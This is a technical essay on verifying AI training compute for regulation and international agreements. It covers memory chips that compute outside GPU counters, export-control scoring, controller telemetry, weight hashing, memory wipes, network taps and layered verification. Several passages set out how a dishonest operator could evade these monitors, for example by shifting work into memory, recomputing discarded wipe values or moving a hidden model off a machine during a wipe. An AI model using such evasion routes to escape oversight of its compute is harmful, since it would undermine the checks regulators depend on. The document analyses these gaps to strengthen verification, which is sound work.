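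Developers generate synthetic data in bulk and would probably use large batches, so most of the computation that uses the weights would stay on the GPU. The attention computation could still move to the memory. The objection is therefore weakest for a developer who uses a lot of private synthetic data with long texts, though even in that case today's memory restricts how much work could go uncounted.

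The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists this kind of hardware, as "in-memory processors", among the chips that US export controls can cover. A chip's score under the rule is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in its number format and summed over all the processing units on the chip. An A100 scores 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800. An AiM chip with 16-bit numbers scores 16, while the lowest threshold in the rule is 1,600. A hundred AiM chips together would reach that, but the rule adds up only units on the same chip. A separate entry covers high-bandwidth memory based on its bandwidth per square millimetre, whether or not it computes.

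The export rule also counts integer arithmetic, so 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second reach the same threshold as 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second. The Commission's annex on training compute requires developers to count floating-point operations the same way at every precision, but has no rule for integer operations. UPMEM's processors work mainly with integers, so even a perfectly accurate counter in the memory might leave developers unsure what to report.

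### What set-up, data and energy can show

Another objection is that even if an operation leaves no signal of its own, the preparation for it and the energy it uses will leave one. This is largely correct, because in every current design a host loads the program and data, and any arithmetic uses electricity. It would be very hard to run a large workload without leaving a trace somewhere in the data centre.

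Evidence that a computation ran may not show what it was or how much computation took place. A record of the program may show what the operator prepared to run, but it doesn't show how long the program ran.

The volume of data loaded is also a poor guide to the amount of computation. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens, going through the whole set 164 times. At 4 bytes per token, the set takes up 244 GB and would easily fit in the main memory of a large AI server. If a monitor recorded the set being loaded once, an estimate based on a single pass would be 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, but the training actually used about 1.5 × 10^23.

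Energy use is better evidence that work took place. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh per day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Converting such a load into FLOP is much less certain because energy per operation varies 25-fold on an A100, and that range may not apply to compute units next to memory banks.

These traces are most useful for setting an upper limit on computation. If a verifier knows that a UPMEM system was in use for an hour, it can conclude that the system performed at most 3.9 × 10^15 operations. The same method works for a whole data centre if the inventory lists the computing memory as well as the accelerators. For A100s with HBM-PIM, including the memory raises the limit by 1.6%.

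If the upper limit on computation is below the legal threshold, the verifier can rule out a run that reaches the threshold without using any counter. Over 100 days, 10,000 such GPUs can perform at most 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10^26. For 100,000 GPUs the limit is 2.7 × 10^26, so the verifier would need to find out how much of that capacity the operator used, and for what.

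## Moving a monitoring point and combining several

Sometimes an upper limit on computation leaves the legal question open, and the verifier has to look for evidence at another point in the hardware. **Relocation** means moving the capture of evidence to another layer so that the verifier can still answer the same question. It has six steps:

1. Restate the question that the old monitoring point answered.
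2. Find a point that the missed work must cross.
3. Choose a signal at that point.
4. Secure the read path from there to the verifier.
5. Recalibrate, because thresholds and conversion factors from the old point won't fit the new signal.
6. Measure the errors again, both false alarms and missed detections.

### Inference that moves partly into memory

Suppose a developer uses the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example to generate private training data, with 32,000 tokens of context. For each new token, the calculations with the weights take 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP and attention takes 8.4 × 10^10. At first, both run on the GPU, and its counter records all of these operations. If the developer then moves attention into HBM-PIM memory, the counter's reading drops by more than a third.

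The verifier wants to know how much compute went into the data, including the samples the developer discarded. A tap at the data centre's boundary can't reveal this, because the data never leave. A tap on the storage links would record the text the developer saves, but not the samples that a program rejects inside the server.

The memory controller is a better place to monitor, because HBM-PIM computes only when the controller sends it a command. If each command drives eight units, and each unit does 16 multiplications and 16 additions, one command performs 256 FLOP. The attention for one token then takes about 330 million commands. Multiplying the number of commands by 256 gives the missing FLOP. The verifier can add this to the GPU's figure without double counting, because the two devices performed separate operations.

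The factor of 256 depends on the memory chip and the number format, so the verifier should check it by running a job of known size. It must also find out how often the counter is wrong. For example, a program that only copies data out of the same addresses would be counted as computation. If such reads added 5% to the count, the total for the token would be about 2% too high.

The developer's change might not matter if the verifier only wants to know whether a declared model produced the answers that leave the data centre. Boundary taps and recomputation can still check that, wherever the attention computation ran.

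### Telemetry in the memory controller

A working device for counting memory requests exists, but it was designed to make servers faster. *Finding NEMO* (Li, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) describes a small telemetry engine for memory controllers, built on a programmable chip in a CXL memory expander. Operating systems need to know which data programs use most so they can keep it in the fastest memory. The usual methods record only a sample of accesses or take up a lot of CPU time, while NEMO processes every request that reaches the controller.

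The engine works on a copy of each request's header, so it doesn't delay the request. It looks up part of the memory address in a table to get the number of a counter, then updates that counter. It can alert the operating system when the counter passes a threshold. To find heavily used data, for example, the operating system can assign one counter to each 2 MiB block of memory. The 8,192 × 8,192 matrix from the earlier examples would occupy 64 such blocks.

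Servers spread their memory addresses over several controllers, each with its own counters. NEMO therefore allows only updates that give the same result in any order, such as addition, so the operating system can combine the counts afterwards. In Li and colleagues' test of bandwidth tracking, NEMO's results were within 0.1% of the true value, and it had about 350 times less overhead than the comparison method.

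An engine like NEMO could count reads in the region of memory that HBM-PIM reserves for computation. But the operating system decides what NEMO counts and reads out the results, so an operator that controls the operating system could exclude that region from the count. A version for verification would need counting rules that the operator can't change and a key to sign the counts. It would also have to be in the GPU, where HBM-PIM's commands originate, rather than in a memory expander.

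A chiplet on the path between the GPU and its HBM could do the same counting in separate silicon, perhaps from a different designer. At 3 TB/s and 32 bytes per request, an H100 would send about 94 billion requests per second, so the chiplet would need many counters working in parallel. It would have access to the data as well as the addresses, which would help the verifier but put the operator's secrets at greater risk. The base die of an HBM stack already sits on this path and could hold the same circuits, but the verifier would then have to trust whoever made the memory.

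### Hashing the weights

Another idea is to hash the weights on their way to the processor and keep a list of the hashes. Training changes the weights at every step, so it would produce a huge number of different hashes. A service that runs finished models would produce only one for each model or part of a model.

One engineer with contacts in the semiconductor industry has suggested adding a small microcontroller to the circuit board for this. But a GPU and its HBM share a package, and the microcontroller would be outside it. During training, the updated weights stay in the HBM, so a chip on the board would detect them only when a program saved or loaded a copy. To hash the weights after every update, the monitor would have to be inside the package or use firmware with access to the HBM, like the firmware that takes Shavit's snapshots.

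Memory that can compute makes the problem worse. With HBM-PIM, the weights can stay in the memory banks during a matrix-vector product, so the GPU receives only the result. Hashing would still show which weights a program had loaded, but not how often it used them. An operator could also leave the main weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, as in LoRA. The list would show this only if it included the added weights.

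### Memory wipes

A memory wipe forces the operator to overwrite everything stored on its machines, so that a hidden model can't survive from one declared job to the next. Each machine fills its memory with data that the verifier can check. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and sets a short deadline for each answer. If the operator had kept a secret model, it would have had no room for some of the data.

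*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes initial experiments run by the engineering company Amodo Design. Sending the data over the network would take two to three hours for a rack with 500 TB of memory and storage, so Amodo has the machine generate the data from a short starting value. The operator could then cheat in a new way, by throwing some values away and recalculating them when the verifier asks for them.

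To prevent this, each value depends on earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

L(n) is the value at location n, H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the locations whose values feed into L(n), and ‖ means concatenation. To recover a discarded value, the operator first has to recover any missing values it depends on. The wipe is secure if q < γ, where q is the number of hashes the operator can compute before the deadline and γ is the smallest number it needs to recover a discarded value.

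Amodo's test machine had an H200 GPU and a 32-core CPU that could compute 40.9 million hashes per second. With a deadline of one millisecond, q for the CPU is 40,900. Amodo set γ at 65,536, the next power of two.

Many of the intermediate values are too easy to recalculate to count as proof. Filling 130 GiB this way would leave 4.4 billion values in memory but require computing 9.1 trillion, which would take 61 hours. Amodo shortened this by dividing the memory into chunks and filling them in parallel. The corrected estimate, scaled up to one compute tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system, is 43 minutes without the disks. Amodo's first published figures left out part of the security requirement.

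Disks are much slower to wipe. A 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s slowed after about 12 GiB and averaged only 160 MiB/s. At that speed, wiping the 15 TB of disk space in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. A daily wipe would take 3% of the machine's time if it skipped the disks, but including them would leave no time for work. Amodo wants to try writing to several disks at once, or keeping storage separate from the compute trays.

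Some memory can't be wiped because it has to hold the program that does the wiping. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, Amodo wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of main memory and all of an attached drive. Amodo expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped on data-centre hardware, but it hasn't yet shown this, and GPU drivers also take up memory. A gigabyte is far too little for a frontier model, but it could hold about 2 billion weights at 4 bits each, or the added weights from many LoRA runs.

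The operator could also move its secret data to another machine during the wipe. Cankaya estimates that reading memory in the same server takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. A probe close to the memory might be able to measure this difference, although nobody has demonstrated this between servers. Amodo's one-millisecond deadline is far too long to detect it, so the verifier would have to wipe all connected machines at the same time or disconnect them first. Network switches also have memory that could hold the data.

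### When the work stays inside the memory chip

| Method | HBM-PIM, which needs a command for each step | UPMEM and M²NDP, which run their own programs |
|---|---|---|
| Counter in the controller of the attached processor | Counts the commands, but may confuse them with ordinary reads | Records the launch and data transfers |
| Chiplet between processor and memory | Same as above, with access to the data | Same as above, with access to the data |
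| Weight hashing | Records which weights a program loaded | Records which weights a program loaded |
| Memory wipe | Removes stored models, but doesn't measure work | Same, if it also reaches the processors' own memory |
| Counter in the memory device | Possible, but not essential | Could count the operations directly |

The entries in this table follow from the devices' designs, since their architects were not thinking about verification. The UPMEM system that Gómez-Luna and colleagues used has 88 KB of instruction memory and scratchpad beside each of its 2,524 processors, or about 220 MB in total. A wipe that filled only the main memory would miss this memory. Processors inside the memory could also help a dishonest operator recalculate discarded values, so the verifier would have to include them in q.

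A counter in the memory device is therefore necessary only if the device runs its own programs, the verifier needs to know the amount of work rather than a limit on it, and the device is fast enough for that amount to matter. For large training runs, today's computing memory is far too slow to meet the last condition.

In a CXL expander with processors, the counter could be in the expander's memory controller, where Li and colleagues put NEMO. If the processors read their data through that controller, the counter would count those reads too. The verifier would still need to know which program ran, because one program may do one operation on each number and another may do fifty. UPMEM's processors read from their own banks, so the counters would have to be inside each memory chip. Li and colleagues chose not to put NEMO in memory modules because the modules have little room for logic and each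 vendor controls them differently.

### Moving inward or outward

Moving a monitor inward means placing it closer to the arithmetic, and moving it outward means placing it on a cable or link, or around a group of machines.

| | Inward | Outward |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Everything the monitored device does, but no other device | All devices behind the link or cable, if their work leaves a trace there |
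| Detail | Operations, programs and data | Mostly inferred from traffic or current |
| Confidentiality | The monitor has access to secrets and must keep them in | A tap can send out hashes, but checking them requires a secure facility |
| Supply chain | The verifier has to trust the makers of the AI chip | Each side can supply devices that it trusts |
| Cost | Possibly new chips | Sensors, taps, guards and computers for the analysis |
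| Delay | Years for new circuits | Possibly months once a design is ready |

Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features to leave the smallest margin of error when a verifier checks claims. But if the features turn out to have a hardware flaw, the owner may have to replace the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

External devices are cheaper individually, but keeping the error small might require one for every AI chip, so millions would have to be made and installed. Using one sensor per rack would be easier but less accurate. Taps also need unencrypted traffic or a shared key. Tapping every link between chips would require redesigned hardware, so the most complete external monitor isn't really a retrofit.

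#### How much to enclose

External monitors need a boundary with known links across it, and the size of the enclosed area affects what they can detect. For inference, Cankaya considers units of a few hundred accelerators, so that the heavy traffic between the parts of a model stays inside the boundary and the tap records prompts, answers and files. Monitoring training requires a larger boundary, possibly around the whole cluster, or expensive taps on the links where accelerators exchange gradients.

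A small enclosure can also restrict what the machines do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link would have enough capacity for text but too little for the gradients of a large training run.

At the rates in the earlier tap example, 128 H100s generate about 48 MB of formatted text per second. A link limited to that rate would take about 11.5 hours to send one full set of gradients for a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes per parameter. Normal training exchanges gradients every few seconds or minutes. Methods that compress updates and send them less often would make the limit less of an obstacle to training, and Scher and Thiergart treat progress in distributed training as one of the main difficulties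 for verification.

Wipes and slow links reinforce each other. To keep a secretly trained model through a wipe, an operator would have to send it out first. With wipes every ten hours, the 2 TB model wouldn't get out in time, though a small set of added weights would.

As with taps, it makes no difference whether a GPU or a memory chip does the arithmetic. But a slow link doesn't hinder training if the model is small enough for a single enclosure.

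#### How long hardware changes take

The engineer who proposed the microcontroller estimates, based on conversations with semiconductor companies, that changing the die would take more than two years. Adding a microcontroller to a board might take a few months, and changing firmware would realistically take one to two months. By this estimate, new monitoring circuits could reach customers no earlier than the chips NVIDIA plans for 2028. These are one person's estimates, and they cover engineering and production but not testing against a hostile government.

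The estimate for the die agrees with the one to four years that Petrie and Aarne give for new circuits. The other estimates have less support. Scher and Thiergart thought that one retrofitted version of flexHEG would probably take less than two years to design and test, but this is only an upper limit, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the estimate for a simple board component. They also wrote that most of the methods they reviewed would first need years of research. Cankaya wants external monitors to be deployable within weeks or months, but that is a design goal, not a measured time.

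A quick firmware update may also be the easiest to attack. Baker and colleagues recommend building and piloting a mechanism, then having expert attackers test it, before manufacturing it in quantity. The engineering estimates leave out most of the time these steps would take.

### Six layers of verification

If every monitoring point has gaps, the obvious remedy is to use several. Baker and colleagues define a verification layer as a set of similar mechanisms that could verify an agreement by itself. To do that, it has to establish four things:

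- The operator's declared work took place as declared.
- That work complies with the rules.
- The declared computers did no large undeclared work.
- The operator has no hidden computers that it could use for a violation.

They propose six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors for physical signals such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A power sensor alone is not a layer, because it helps only with the third task. The verifier also has to rerun some of the declared work, test the models and track the chips.

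Moving a counter into the memory improves one part of one layer. It helps account for what declared machines did, but it doesn't help find a hidden data centre. A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught. If a monitoring system has four tasks, with detection chances of 95%, 90%, 95% and 40%, the chance of catching a careful cheater is about 40%, and raising the 90% to 99% doesn't change that.

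Layers are independent to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Chip features fail if the manufacturer is dishonest or an attacker finds a flaw. External monitors don't rely on the AI chip, but they fail if someone tampers with or bypasses them. The three layers based on people fail if only a few loyal employees know about the violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, so keeping a large project secret would be hard today. Baker and colleagues point out that secrecy may get easier as AI takes over more of the work.

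The layers based on people also protect the technical ones, because tampering with thousands of devices takes staff who might talk. But the six layers are not fully independent. Network taps and power sensors may both rely on the same guards and the same trusted computers for analysis, and whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same employees.

### Why a second monitor may add little

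Suppose two monitors each detect 90% of violations. If their failures are independent, both miss the same violation 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so together they detect 99%.

Now suppose that both send their readings over the same path, and that the operator manages to falsify this path in 8% of cases. Whenever that happens, both monitors fail. The chance that both miss a violation is

c + (1 − c) × m₁ × m₂

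where c is the chance that the shared path fails, and m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each monitor fails when the path is sound. To detect 90% overall, each monitor must miss about 2.2% of violations over a sound path. Both then miss 8.04% together, so the pair detects about 92%. The second monitor adds two percentage points instead of nine.

Separate paths don't help if both monitors miss the same kind of work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier scored 43% on the hardest disguised training it had not encountered before. An independent second monitor with the same score would raise detection to about 68%. But a power probe may rely on much the same rhythm of training steps. If a disguise hides that rhythm from both, detection stays at 43%, even though the probe has its own cable and read path. An operator that knows about the shared weakness will use it every time, so an average over many test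 workloads is a poor guide to how often the monitors would catch that operator.

The same problem affects false alarms. In the earlier example, the classifier wrongly flagged about 303 of 9,900 GPUs. If the verifier acts only when a second, independent monitor with the same error rates also flags a GPU, about nine false alarms remain, and the two together still detect almost 98% of training. But if both monitors misclassify the same unusual workloads, nearly all 303 remain. This is a realistic concern because the errors Rahman and Tajdari report seem to come from particular workloads.

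To find out how much a second monitor adds, researchers have to run both on the same workloads, including disguised ones, and report how often they fail together, which can't be worked out from their separate accuracy figures. A verifier can reduce the risk of joint failure in advance by choosing monitors with different signals, owners and suppliers. Cankaya applies this idea to the secure facility for recomputation, where at least three sets of computers from different supply chains would check one another, including one set trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The protection depends on the sets not sharing the same flaw.

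### Secure chips or external monitors

Researchers disagree about where to put most of the effort. Cankaya recommends that the field largely give up on developing general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. Attackers can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing the doping of its transistors, which adds no circuits and is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with very simple chips. External monitors avoid this problem because each side needs to trust only its own electronics and can inspect the simple optical parts that both rely on.

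The security record of existing chips supports this view. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware for confidential computing and related protections. Hardware security experts told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely hire leading outside researchers to attack their products. Chip security can improve, however. People used to break the protections on iPhones routinely, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years.

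The argument for secure chips is that they are more precise than external monitors, which have to infer what a chip does. Some of the calculations needed for that inference are still unsolved. Baker and colleagues think external monitors are most useful where a fairly small share of unexplained computing is acceptable. That share becomes more dangerous over time, because the same capability takes less compute and developers have more compute available. If 5% of a data centre's work can stay hidden, ten times as much work can stay hidden in a data centre ten times as large.

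External monitors also shift the problem of trust from the chip to the building that houses it, so rival states would have to admit one another's inspectors. Scher and Thiergart consider such access a workable substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, if governments want an agreement badly enough.

The disagreement is partly about what to verify. Cankaya considers total training FLOP and the split between training and inference too coarse to prevent secret development, and wants evidence that identifies each workload. Traffic that contains the actual prompts and answers is more useful for this than any counter. A regulator that has to apply a FLOP threshold needs to know the amount of computation, which counters close to the arithmetic would measure most directly.

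The two approaches could also be used in sequence. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with methods that are ready sooner and adding secure chips later. Computing memory may be a better place to build in monitoring than GPUs, because manufacturers are still designing the base dies and standards that would have to include a counter. Adding a counter now would be much cheaper than replacing the memory later, though nobody yet knows whether computing memory will ever do enough of the AI computation to justify the counter.
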